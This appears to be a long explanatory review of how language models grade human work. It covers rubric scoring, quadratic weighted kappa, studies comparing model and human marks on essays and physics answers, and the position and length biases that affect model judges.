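# How a Language Model Should Behave When It Grades Human Work

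## What does a grader do, and how is a grade checked?

Language models now mark exam essays, sort job applications and review scientific papers. A grader is a model used this way, together with its instructions. A submission is the work it grades, and a rubric is the written criteria and score levels it uses. Computers have graded work for about sixty years, but for most of that time engineers had to build or train a program for each kind of task. A language model can grade a submission with only the submission and a rubric in plain language.

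In spring 2024, Estonia's Education and Youth Board held a trial of its digital school-leaving exams. Ninth-graders read two texts about children's diet and weight, then wrote about 200 words on how teenagers eat, and two human assessors marked each essay. For *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues had several OpenAI and Google models mark 781 of these essays by the official rubric, which has nine criteria worth 0 to 3 points each.

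For each mark, the model receives a set of instructions and, separately, the essay. The instructions contain the assignment as the student saw it, a note that the writer is only a ninth-grader, one criterion with a description of every score level, and the form the answer should take. On the criterion for using sources, for example, a student earns 3 points for at least one example from the two texts, properly quoted or paraphrased and developed with the student's own thoughts. An unclear reference lowers the mark to 2. An essay that only picks up the theme of a source, without citing it or tying the example clearly to the student's own thinking, gets 1, and an essay with no relevant example gets 0. The model returns a few keywords of justification in Estonian and then a single number. Karjus and colleagues wanted the keywords partly for debugging. The keywords are more text from the same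 model, so it would be a mistake to read them as a record of how it arrived at the number.

The other eight criteria need eight more requests. Karjus and colleagues asked about one criterion at a time so that, for example, bad spelling could not lower the mark for argument. The repetition turned 400,000 tokens of student writing (tokens are the word fragments that models process) into 9.1 million, which cost about $20 with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Their prompt contained no marked examples, but *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, describes set-ups that add a few marked answers to the rubric.

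Scoring against a rubric is only one way of grading. In pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two submissions, and a statistical model uses many such choices to place every submission on a common scale. No More Marking, a British assessment company, runs school writing assessments this way. *The black box of AI assessment*, by the company's Christodoulou and Wheadon, explains that AI makes 90% of the judgments and people make the rest, so that a person still sees every piece of writing twice. Comparison avoids arguments over what exactly separates a 2 from a 3, but a ranking alone does not show whether the best essay in a weak class deserves a pass. A grader can also write feedback, with or without a mark. A comment has no number to compare with a teacher's, so the usual measures of agreement do not apply to it.

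### Who acts on the mark

The harm a wrong mark does depends on what happens to it next. The most cautious arrangement uses the machine to check people. For the essays in the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe a procedure in which one human rater and a program called e-rater both score the essay. The human score stands unless there is a discrepancy, in which case a second person reads the essay and the two human scores are averaged. The program's score can trigger another reading but never enters the grade. Another merit of such parallel marking, according to Williamson, is that the human marker cannot anchor on the machine's score because they do not see it first.

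A grader can also assist a human marker. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a Cambridge-led project, gives examples: ranking submissions by predicted quality, picking out uncertain cases for closer attention, and expanding a marker's brief comments into fuller feedback.

Texas has gone further and made the machine the primary marker of open-ended answers in its school tests, starting in December 2023, as The Texas Tribune reported. An automated engine scores every answer first, and the Texas Education Agency then sends at least 25% of them to human scorers to monitor the engine. Up to three quarters of the answers therefore get only a machine's mark. Williamson asks whether people must re-mark everything if the sample turns up a bad mark that nobody can explain. Having a person review every mark would avoid this problem, but it saves no labour, and the reviewer may approve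 the machine's marks without checking them.

When a language model is the sole marker, nobody checks its grades. Ofqual's rules do not permit this for regulated qualifications in England, and the staff and students OPRAISE consulted did not endorse it either.

### From counting commas to reading a rubric

The program that checks GRE essays is a much older kind of machine than the models in the Estonian trial. Computer grading began in December 1964, when Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut. His paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* described the first results three years later. Clerks typed 272 high-school essays onto punched cards, and an IBM computer counted 30 features of each, including commas, prepositions, spelling errors, average word length and essay length. Page called these features "proxes" because they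 only approximate the qualities a reader cares about, such as apt word choice. A regression then found the weights that best predicted teachers' judgments of quality, and the predictions had a correlation of .71 with those judgments. In a further test on 138 essays by other students, Page printed the correlations between five judges, who were four teachers and the computer, and challenged readers to identify the computer.

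ETS, the testing company behind the GRE, has used e-rater since 1999. It too works from features of the writing, though more refined ones, such as grammar, sentence variety and organization. Later systems used neural networks that learned from human-marked answers which features to use. Large language models can work from the rubric itself, without marked answers. Williamson notes that something was lost with these changes. An expert can trace how a feature-counting program arrived at a mark, and the program gives the same answer the same mark every time. Neither is guaranteed with a prompted language model.

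### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent gradings of the same work agree. Validity is how far a grade reflects the skill or knowledge that the test is for. Page's program was perfectly reliable in the narrow sense that a second run would reproduce the first. But putting a good essay's sentences in random order would leave nearly all the thirty counts and the mark unchanged, even though the argument would be lost. Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored order and sequence. The number of words in the essay had the largest weight in his regression. Christodoulou and Wheadon imagine a grader that measures only length. Its marks would be highly reproducible but a very poor measure of how well anyone writes.

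Language models can also give very repeatable marks. OPRAISE had three models re-mark 100 essays over five days, and between 84% and 99% of each model's marks were identical, but this is not evidence that the marks were right.

Poor reliability limits validity, because the more a mark varies at random, the less it can reflect the quality of the work. In test theory, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers. ETS reports a reliability of 0.94 for the GRE's quantitative section and 0.77 for its essay section, so nearly a quarter of the variation in essay scores is noise. Not all of that noise comes from the marking, because the essay figure is based on people who took the test twice, and the same person may write better on one day than on another.

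### A measure of agreement

Reliability is fairly easy to check by grading the same work again. Validity is harder to check, and the usual shortcut is to compare the grader's marks with a person's. The research synthesis *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reports that researchers most often measure this agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK).

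Counting exact matches would be simpler, but two graders who both give mostly 2s will often match by luck. Correlation has a different flaw. A grader that adds one mark to every essay correlates perfectly with the original marks and agrees with none of them. QWK corrects for luck and also penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The definition, which *DSBench* (2024), a collection of data-science tasks, reproduces from an essay-scoring competition, is:

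QWK = 1 − (Σ w·O) / (Σ w·E), with w = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here i and j are the marks the two graders give, and N is the number of possible marks. O is the number of submissions that received each pair of marks. E is the number expected if each grader's overall mix of marks stayed the same but the two graders' marks were unrelated. The weight w is zero where the graders agree and grows with the square of the difference between their marks.

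In this invented example, graders A and B each mark ten essays from 0 to 3. Each cell of the table shows how many essays received that pair of marks.

| | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gives 0** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **A gives 1** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **A gives 2** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **A gives 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

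The graders agree on six essays and differ by one mark on four. The divisor (N − 1)² is 9 for every cell and cancels out, so we can just add up squared distances. The observed disagreement is 4 × 1² = 4. The expected disagreement depends on how often each pair of grades would occur by chance, which is the row total times the column total, divided by ten. A gives a 3 twice and B gives a 1 four times, so that pair would occur 2 × 4 / 10 = 0.8 times. The two grades are two marks apart, so this cell contributes 0.8 × 2² = 3.2. The total for all cells is 12.2, so QWK = 1 − 4 / 12.2, or about 0.67.

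A QWK of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows a convention that calls values from 0.2 up to 0.4 "fair" agreement, from 0.4 up to 0.6 "moderate", from 0.6 up to 0.8 "substantial", and from 0.8 "almost perfect". The field uses these cut-offs out of habit, with no evidence behind them.

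Two changes to the example show what QWK measures. Suppose B gives every essay a 2. B is then within one mark of A on nine essays out of ten, but QWK is 0 because B's marks don't distinguish better essays from worse ones. Now suppose instead that each grader gives five 1s and five 2s, and that they again agree on six essays and differ by one mark on four. The expected disagreement falls to 5, and QWK drops from 0.67 to 0.20. The graders are as close to each other as before, but there is less difference between the essays for them to detect. *Beyond Holistic Scores* lists this dependence on the spread of scores among the measure's known weaknesses, along with the fixed quadratic penalty, which may not match how serious an error is under a given rubric. A QWK from one exam is therefore hard to compare with a QWK from another.

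### Human marks as a yardstick

All of this assumes that the human mark is worth matching. Estonia's upper secondary exam gives an idea of how far that holds. Two experts mark each essay without seeing each other's marks, and the student receives the average. If the two differ by more than 30%, a third expert reads the essay. Karjus and colleagues obtained the figures from the exam board:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
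|---|---|---|
| Essays | 7,220 | 7,672 |
| Needed a third marker | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Needed a fourth marker | 10 essays | 7 essays |
| Appeals | 69 | 96 |
| Appeals that raised the score | 51% | 60% |

Only about one student in a hundred appealed, presumably those with the most reason to feel unfairly treated, so the appeals don't show that half of all marks are too low. The third-marker figures of 5.5% and 8.5% understate real disagreement, because two experts can differ by 25% without triggering another reading. Among the 764 twelfth-grade trial essays, for example, one set of human marks contained seven perfect scores and the other contained two, but no essay had a perfect score in both.

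Some disagreement between markers is plain error. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who review the big disagreements between people and AI after every assessment, report that most come from a person who pressed the wrong button or struggled with bad handwriting. Their company sells the AI judging, but the claim is plausible. Some disagreement comes from the rubric. Under the Estonian rubric, markers must judge whether a title is "captivating" and whether two mistakes are of the same type, because a repeated mistake counts only once. Other disagreement is legitimate. Williamson applies the idea of a marker's accuracy to questions with one correct mark, and speaks only of agreement for essays, where a range of marks may be defensible. Even when people just have to choose the better of two pieces of creative writing, two of them agree about 85% of the time, by Christodoulou and Wheadon's count.

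A grader's agreement with one person means little unless we know how well two people agree on the same work. Averaging several human marks gives a steadier reference, which is why Karjus and colleagues used the mean of their two assessors' marks. But averaging does not remove a prejudice that the assessors share, and a grader that matches them closely will reproduce it. This is one reason Williamson holds that agreement with human marks cannot establish validity on its own.

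The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Newton, who argues that the public forgives random error in exams more readily than bias because random error favours no one. Many human markers, each with their own habits, produce a lot of random error. A single model that marks a whole year group may produce much less. But if the model undervalues some kind of writing, every student who writes that way loses marks, and a second reading by the same model will not correct the error.

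## How well do model grades agree with human grades?

Agreement depends mainly on the kind of work. When a question has a definite answer, models rank submissions in much the same order as people do. On short school essays, a model's total usually falls within the range of two human markers' totals. On university essays, agreement is moderate at best. Models also tend to give essays middling marks whatever their quality, so their marks differ most from human marks on the best and worst essays.

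### University essays

For the OPRAISE project, 125 psychology students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University volunteered 761 assignments that staff had already marked for their degrees. The Cambridge students wrote theirs in exam halls, at about 1,300 words each. The Manchester students wrote coursework of about 1,700 words, and Nottingham supplied some of both. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each marked every assignment out of 100. OPRAISE reported the first results in May, and *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik et al., 2026) gave a fuller analysis in October.

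Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the assignments and kept the prompt with the smallest error. They then compared model marks with human marks on the other 608 assignments. The table gives their results for a weighted average of the three models. A band is a class of British degree. A First requires at least 70 marks, an upper second 60, a lower second 50 and a Third 40. Anything lower is a Fail.

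| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Same band as the human mark | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| QWK | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Average difference in marks | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

The band figures look worse when compared with a marker who gives every assignment 65. That marker would match the human band on 53% of the Cambridge work and 36% of the Manchester work, the shares that people placed in the 60s. The models matched the human band ten percentage points more often than this at Cambridge, but no more often at Manchester. They were still better than such a marker, whose QWK would be 0, because they could to some extent tell stronger work from weaker.

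Each assignment had only one official mark, so Corsi and colleagues could not measure how well two people would have agreed on the same work. They instead use older research in which pairs of markers on psychology degrees correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93. The combined models' rank correlation with the human marks was 0.68 at Cambridge, well within that range. It was 0.48 at Nottingham, just above the bottom of the range, and 0.39 at Manchester, below it.

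The October analysis shows that the range of grades explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Cambridge and Manchester. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, published in May, reports that the researchers first suspected this range. Cambridge had few very weak assignments and Manchester had a wide spread, so a model that grades mid-range work best would make larger errors at Manchester. But even among assignments that people had placed in the 60s, the models were off by 2.4 marks at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester. The rest of the difference could come from the assignments, the students' writing or less consistent human marking, but the data are not enough to separate these causes.

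The best model also differed between universities. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at Manchester. A university that relied on Cambridge's results could therefore choose the wrong model. Corsi and colleagues conclude that each institution has to test a grader on its own students' work, and test it again whenever the model changes. Their results do not cover any model released after March 2026.

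### Middling marks for everyone

All three models showed central tendency, the habit of giving middling marks to all work. Corsi and colleagues report the average error at each level of the human mark:

| Human mark | Average error of the model marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 too high |
| 50–59 | 2.9 too high |
| 60–64 | 1.7 too low |
| 65–69 | 3.9 too low |
| 70 and above | 11.9 too low |

An error of 12 marks is larger than a whole degree class. When people placed two assignments 10 marks apart, the models placed them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. The standard deviation of the models' marks was 46% to 83% of that of the human marks, depending on the model and the university.

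Some of this would happen with any second marker, because a very high mark is often due in small part to luck with the marker, and another reader would on average give a lower one. But the effect should be much smaller. If two people's marks are equally spread out and correlate at 0.7, a 10-mark gap in one person's marks becomes, on average, a 7-mark gap in the other's. Even at 0.47, the lowest correlation in the older research, the gap would be almost 5 marks.

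The choice of prompts may have contributed to this pattern, because the researchers selected the prompt with the smallest squared error, a measure that favours grades near the average. It can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers found the same pattern with other methods. In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment*, Lundgren (2024) had GPT-4 mark 60 master's essays in social science with four prompts. Its grades covered a narrower range than the human grades and agreed poorly with them, and changing the grading instructions made no significant difference. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) describes a study with the University of Melbourne in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays, using seven criteria and four ways of prompting. They too gave strong essays lower marks than human graders did, and weak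 essays higher marks. The announcement does not name the versions, so it is hard to know how current the result is.

Central tendency, or marking too close to the middle of the scale, matters most when a mark decides a student's degree class or whether they pass. It does little harm to a student who deserves a 62, because the model marks that work accurately, but it could deny a First to a student who deserves a 74 or pass one who should have failed.

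### Three models with the same errors

OPRAISE's re-marking test showed that each model gives nearly the same marks every time, so a second run does not help to correct the errors. A second model would help if the errors were random.

Comparing a model's grade with other models' grades does not help much either, because the three models agreed with one another far better than with people. OPRAISE reports a QWK above 0.74 for every pair of models. All three chose the same band for only 56% of the assignments, but at least two agreed on more than 99%, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring bands.

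The three models also tended to be wrong in the same direction. On 63% of the assignments, all three marked too high or all three marked too low. Corsi and colleagues calculate that this would happen on only 19% if the errors were independent. Because the models shared errors, averaging their marks gave no reliable gain over the best single model. The main benefit of averaging was that nobody had to guess in advance which model would be best. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester, where they agreed with people least, so a university can't take their agreement as a sign that a mark is right.

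Some of the errors that the three models share may actually be the human marker's mistakes. Each assignment has only one human mark, so the analysis can't tell the two apart. If a tired marker missed an assignment's merit and all three models gave it the higher mark it deserved, the analysis would count the models as wrong. Several independent human marks for each assignment would show how often this happens.

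The features of an essay that predict model marks give some reason to think that the models do share a bias. OPRAISE reported in May that model marks rose with an essay's length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and use of connecting words, while human marks hardly followed any of these. The October analysis, which uses 33 features of the writing, corrects part of this. Length, together with how much information the text carries, was the strongest predictor of both human and model marks. A richer vocabulary also went with higher marks from both. Only sentence complexity raised the model marks but had no detectable relation to the human marks.

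The bigger difference is that these features, together with the university, account for 38.5% of the variation in the combined model marks but 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. For single models the share is between 32% and 36.5%. Some of this difference arises because steady marks are easier to predict than noisy ones. These are also only correlations, and students who write long, varied sentences may also argue better. Still, a grader that relies so heavily on how a text is written may miss much of what the human markers were looking for.

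### School essays

Karjus and colleagues were much more favourable, judging automated scoring of the Estonian trial exams to be comparable to human marking. They used older models, from 2024 and 2025, on the essays from grades 9 and 12. The nine criteria add up to 27 points, and the human average was 16.1 in grade 9 and 13.9 in grade 12. The table compares each model's totals with the average of the two human markers.

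| Grade and model | Average bias | Average size of error | Within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 9, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| 9, GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 9, GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 12, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

The "human range" runs from the sum of the lower human mark on each criterion to the sum of the higher marks. If one marker was stricter on spelling and the other on argument, the range is wider than the difference between their totals. Scoring within it is therefore a fairly easy test, yet even the best model failed it on about a third of the grade 9 essays. The paper's concluding claim that the models were "always staying within the human score range" does not fit these figures. The grade 9 results are still good.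 On some criteria, such as vocabulary, the models were about as far from the human average as a single human marker was, and that comparison favours the human, whose own mark makes up half of the average.

Newer models cannot explain why the Estonian results look better than the British ones, because the Estonian models were older. The tasks differ in several ways that probably matter:

- **Length and subject.** The grade 9 students wrote about 200 words on a single everyday topic. The psychology students wrote six to nine times as much, on 87 different assignments, about the research in their field.
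- **Rubric.** The Estonian models marked each criterion separately, while the British models had to settle on one mark out of 100. A detailed rubric is no guarantee of better marks, though: in the British study the full university rubric improved no model, and it made Gemini 3 Flash clearly worse.
- **Benchmark.** Estonia had the steadier benchmark, with two human marks per essay instead of one.
- **Easy cases.** Some Estonian students did not take the trial seriously and wrote a few words or a poem. A zero for such work is easy to predict.

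The two studies also use different measures, and Karjus and colleagues do not report QWK, so the exact size of the difference is unknown. Within the Estonian data, the two models that marked both grades did worse on the grade 12 exam, which has a similar rubric but asks for twice the length, at least two sources and more abstract argument. GPT-4.1 erred there mostly by being too lenient, since its average bias of 4.68 points is nearly as large as its average error. Prompting it to be less lenient reduced the bias only to 4.27.

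Karjus and colleagues also trained a simpler statistical program to predict the human marks from counts of spelling corrections, rare words and other features. It did as well as the language models or better on the five criteria that concern language and formatting. Part of its advantage is that, unlike the language models, it could give fractions of a mark. It was most clearly ahead on criteria such as punctuation, where a dedicated correction tool can count the mistakes.

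Wider evidence on essays is just as uneven. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* covers 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025, most of them using GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Within one study it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays. The reviewers did not average the results because they were so mixed, which seems right. They note that many of the values fall below 0.70, the level of agreement between machine and human grades that testing researchers prefer. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, and agreement tended to be higher on well-known public essay collections than on ordinary classroom work. Only seven of the studies covered essays that test knowledge of a subject, so the review provides little evidence about university marking.

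### Questions with a definite answer

A study from Durham University's physics department shows the effect of the task more directly, because the same models marked several kinds of work. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. Only the first three marked the plots (graphs that students made with code), because the other two did not accept images. The QWK column gives the lowest and highest values among the models.

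| Work | Amount | What the models had to go on | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and textbook questions | 1,151 answers | No solution | 0.78–0.87 |
| School and textbook questions | The same answers | The correct solution | 0.85–0.91 |
| University exam questions | 771 answers | No solution | 0.55–0.66 |
| Plots | 1,400 plots | A general 0–5 scale | 0.73–0.93 |
| Essays | 55 scripts of five short essays | No marking guidance | 0.00–0.05 |

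GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers to the questions, because the researchers had no student answers they could use. Real students make different mistakes and express themselves less tidily, so Yeadon and colleagues treat the figures for questions as an upper bound. The plots are better evidence of how models grade real students, since many of them were students' own work. However, the models had an advantage over the human markers on the plots, because they were also given the notebook that led up to each one.

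On the school and textbook questions, all five models sometimes made the same grading error. One question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer left out the pressure of the air above the water and was too small by a factor of almost seven, yet all five models gave it full marks. Another question asks how much longer a 100-metre football field is than a 100-yard one. The textbook's answer is 9.4 yards, and all five models gave zero to an answer of 9.361. Without a solution to check against, every model gave full marks on 13 questions where the human marker gave none. With the correct solution, this happened on only two. But the number of good answers that every model rejected rose from 9 to 12, perhaps because the solution made the models more rigid about wording and rounding.

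The models also relied too heavily on the solution they were given. Yeadon and colleagues gave them deliberately false solutions, for example with the sign reversed or the number ten times too large. The average error of the five models combined was 13% of the available marks with no solution, 8% with the correct one, and 32% with a false one. A mistake in the answer key would therefore carry over into students' marks. A human marker's error was about 5%.

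No model's ranking of the essays had a correlation with the human ranking that was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the five human markers barely agreed with each other either, with an average correlation of 0.054 between pairs. The reliability of a single marker was only 0.035. By the standard formula, averaging five such markers raises reliability to about 0.15, so even a perfect grader would correlate only about 0.4 with their average. The essays are therefore a poor test of grading, and the results are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. Most of the human marks were also close together, with a standard deviation of 6 marks out of 100, compared with 22 for the plots, which left much less difference for any grader to detect.

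The essays also show that a small average error can be misleading. When the researchers added marking guidance and five example scripts with their marks, the average error of the combined models fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2. Two human markers differed by 6.8 on average, so by this measure the models did better than people. But they ranked the essays no better than before. They had learned the usual range of marks from the examples, and could stay close to the human average by giving nearly everyone a mark in the mid-60s.

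Models can disagree with human graders even when answers are short. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, analysed 890 results from earlier studies in which models scored children's short answers to the same ten questions. Models agreed with people less on reading questions than on science questions, where an answer is more often a matter of fact. GPT-type models also did worse than encoders, an older kind of model that reads a text in both directions at once and does not write text. Hardy estimates the difference at 0.37 but warns that only the direction of such estimates is reliable. With prompting alone, even GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 did far worse than the baseline programs of 2012.

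These results are hard to compare with the Durham results, because the models were older and the answers were written by children, with invented spellings and half-finished thoughts. But how well people agreed on a question did not predict how well models agreed with people on it, so a school cannot assume that a question its teachers find easy to mark will be easy for a model.

### Too generous or too severe?

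Models are sometimes harsher than human graders and sometimes more generous. At Durham, models grading essays without guidance gave an average mark of 52, while the human average was 66. At Cardiff, ChatGPT was more generous than people in all but one of the comparisons, and the largest difference in average marks was 16.1. The three models in the British psychology study were slightly too severe overall, by 0.8 to 4.2 marks depending on the model and the university. In Estonia, Gemini 1.5 Pro was severe and GPT-4.1 was generous on the same grade 9 essays. An earlier paper, *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024), found that ChatGPT graded more strictly than human raters or Meta's Llama did.

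So a model's severity depends on the task and the prompt as much as on the model, and people have to measure it again for each use. Central tendency is much more consistent, but not universal. On the Durham essays, models grading without guidance spread their marks more widely than humans did, with a standard deviation of 11 marks against 6. Part of that spread comes from pooling five models that differ greatly in severity. Grok 4.1 was off by about 10 marks on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 25.

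Model grades can also be fair on average but have large errors for individual students. Cardiff University reports that human and model marks for whole essays were relatively similar overall, but 40 marks apart on one essay.

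## Do order, length and context change the grade?

Order, length and context can all change the grade, by amounts that differ greatly between models. Researchers measure this by changing only a submission's place in the prompt, the padding in it or the information around it. Most of these experiments use chatbot answers, summaries or research proposals instead of student work, so they are better evidence that an effect exists than of its size in a classroom.

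### Order

Position bias is a change in the verdict caused only by the order of the submissions. If a grader reads essay A, then essay B, and picks A, the teacher can't tell whether A is better or merely came first. The teacher can check by asking again with B first. If the grader picks the same essay both times, it chose based on content, but if it picks the same position both times, whether first or second, it chose based on order.

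Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applied this test to an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. Żatuchin was mainly studying whether models favour their own text, but the data for 27 runs also show how often the model chose the first description, which ranged from 11% to 92% of the time. Order decided between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. The results also varied when the same comparison was repeated on the same day. GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another.

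In an invented example, a grader with such a habit compares 100 pairs of texts, each with one human text and one model text. It judges every pair in both orders, which makes 200 verdicts.

| What decides the pair | Pairs | Verdicts | Verdicts for the model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Content, in favour of the model text | 45 | 90 | 90 |
| Content, in favour of the human text | 15 | 30 | 0 |
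| Total | 100 | 200 | 130 |

The model text gets 130 of 200 verdicts, or 65%. Among the 60 pairs that content decided, it wins 45, or 75%. Each of the other 40 pairs gives one verdict to each side, which pulls the total towards 50%. So averaging the two orders treats both kinds of text alike, but it hides part of the preference and leaves the grader as biased as before. In Żatuchin's data, leaving out the items that order decided changed a run's result by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42 at most. The 75% may overstate the preference, though, because order may mostly decide the pairs that are hard to separate, and an unbiased grader might split those evenly.

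Żatuchin's data cover only models from 2024 or earlier. The best newer models are steadier, but order still affects them. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. One proposal in each pair came from a published paper, and the other was the same text with one methodological flaw added. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 chose the sound version 86% to 88% of the time, but they chose it in both orders for only 78% to 79% of the pairs. (Where Fable 5 declined a pair, its figures use Opus 5's answers.) For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 66% and 43%. A pair that a model gets right in only one order counts half towards the first figure and nothing towards the second, so doubling the gap between the figures gives the share of pairs where order changed the choice. That share was about a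 sixth for Opus 5 and Fable 5 and nearly half for Opus 4.6.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary grading, because Ebadian and colleagues removed the easiest pairs and the added flaw typically changed only 2% of the text. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, position bias is strongest when two items are close in quality. But a teacher also most needs help with close pairs.

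A reader can't tell from a single explanation that the model's judgment depends on the order of the proposals. When a model was right in only one order, its reasoning in that order correctly explained the planted flaw in 85.5% of cases. In those cases the model could find the flaw, but it overlooked or excused it when the proposals were swapped. One model called the exclusion of failed attempts a red flag in one order and praised it in the other.

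Models also differ in which position they favour. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models compare chatbot answers in seven languages, and the usual bias was towards the first answer. DeepSeek-V3 had almost no overall bias towards either position, but it was still unreliable, keeping its verdict after a swap in only 78% of comparisons.

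Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reports negligible position bias in five recent models, based on a test that showed each model two identical answers and allowed a tie. A model that detects that the texts are identical will choose a tie, which is little evidence of how it would treat two different essays of similar quality.

Order does less harm when a grade combines many comparisons, because the errors largely cancel out, than when a single comparison decides which applicant gets an interview. In *LCES* (2025), an experiment on student essays, swapping the essays changed 51.4% of the verdicts of Mistral-7B, a small model, on one collection, but correcting for order raised its QWK there only from 0.510 to 0.536. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports something similar for political statements. Swapping changed the verdict on nearly 9% of pairs, compared with 1.4% when the researchers repeated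 identical requests, but the scales built from the two orders correlated at 0.982.

A grader should give the same verdict in both orders, or call a tie in both. The simplest remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and count any disagreement as a tie. Soumik tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 400 comparisons that people had also judged. The model's agreement with the human judgments rose by 4.7 percentage points, at double the cost. The ties also show which pairs a person should look at. *DIAL* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to include display order as a term in the statistical model that turns comparisons into a scale, so that a consistent preference for one position does not count as quality.

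Scoring each submission alone removes this kind of position bias completely, but when Ebadian and colleagues did so, every model became less accurate, by 4 to 19 percentage points. The order of the score levels in the rubric can also affect the grade. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated a rubric's five score levels so that each appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased model would then choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. On 15% to 41% of questions, changing the order of the levels changed which answer scored highest. Averaging over three random orders gives about two-thirds of the benefit of averaging over ten, but averaging improved agreement with people mainly for the models with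 a strong bias.

### Length

A grader has length bias if it gives longer text a higher grade when that text is no better by the rubric. Comparing the grades of long and short essays can't establish this bias, because long essays often have more content. A better test is to pad a text without improving it. Soumik made 50 pairs of answers that deserved a tie, with one answer about 2.8 times as long as the other. The table shows the share of pairs in which a model chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

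| Model | Preference for the longer answer, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 |
| GPT-4o | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 |

Soumik concludes that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers concise answers, but the 12-point margin amounts to only six of the 50 pairs. He also paired complete answers with cut-off versions, and every model chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This shows that Claude and GPT-4o don't simply favour short text. It doesn't rule out a preference for long text in the other three models, because a grader that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score on this test.

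Mikhailov and colleagues found that when comparing ordinary answers, models chose the longer one 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. When judging overall quality, models and people chose the longer answer about equally often if the two were similar in length, but models chose it 9.1 percentage points more often if it was at least twice as long. These answers also differed in content, so length may not explain the whole gap.

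Training on human preferences is a likely cause of the bias toward longer answers. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People often choose the longer answer because it contains more information. The reward model can then learn to reward length itself, even when the extra words add nothing. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier research that fits this account. In that research, longer answers won mainly because they carried more information, but GPT-4 also tended to prefer long answers that were wrong.

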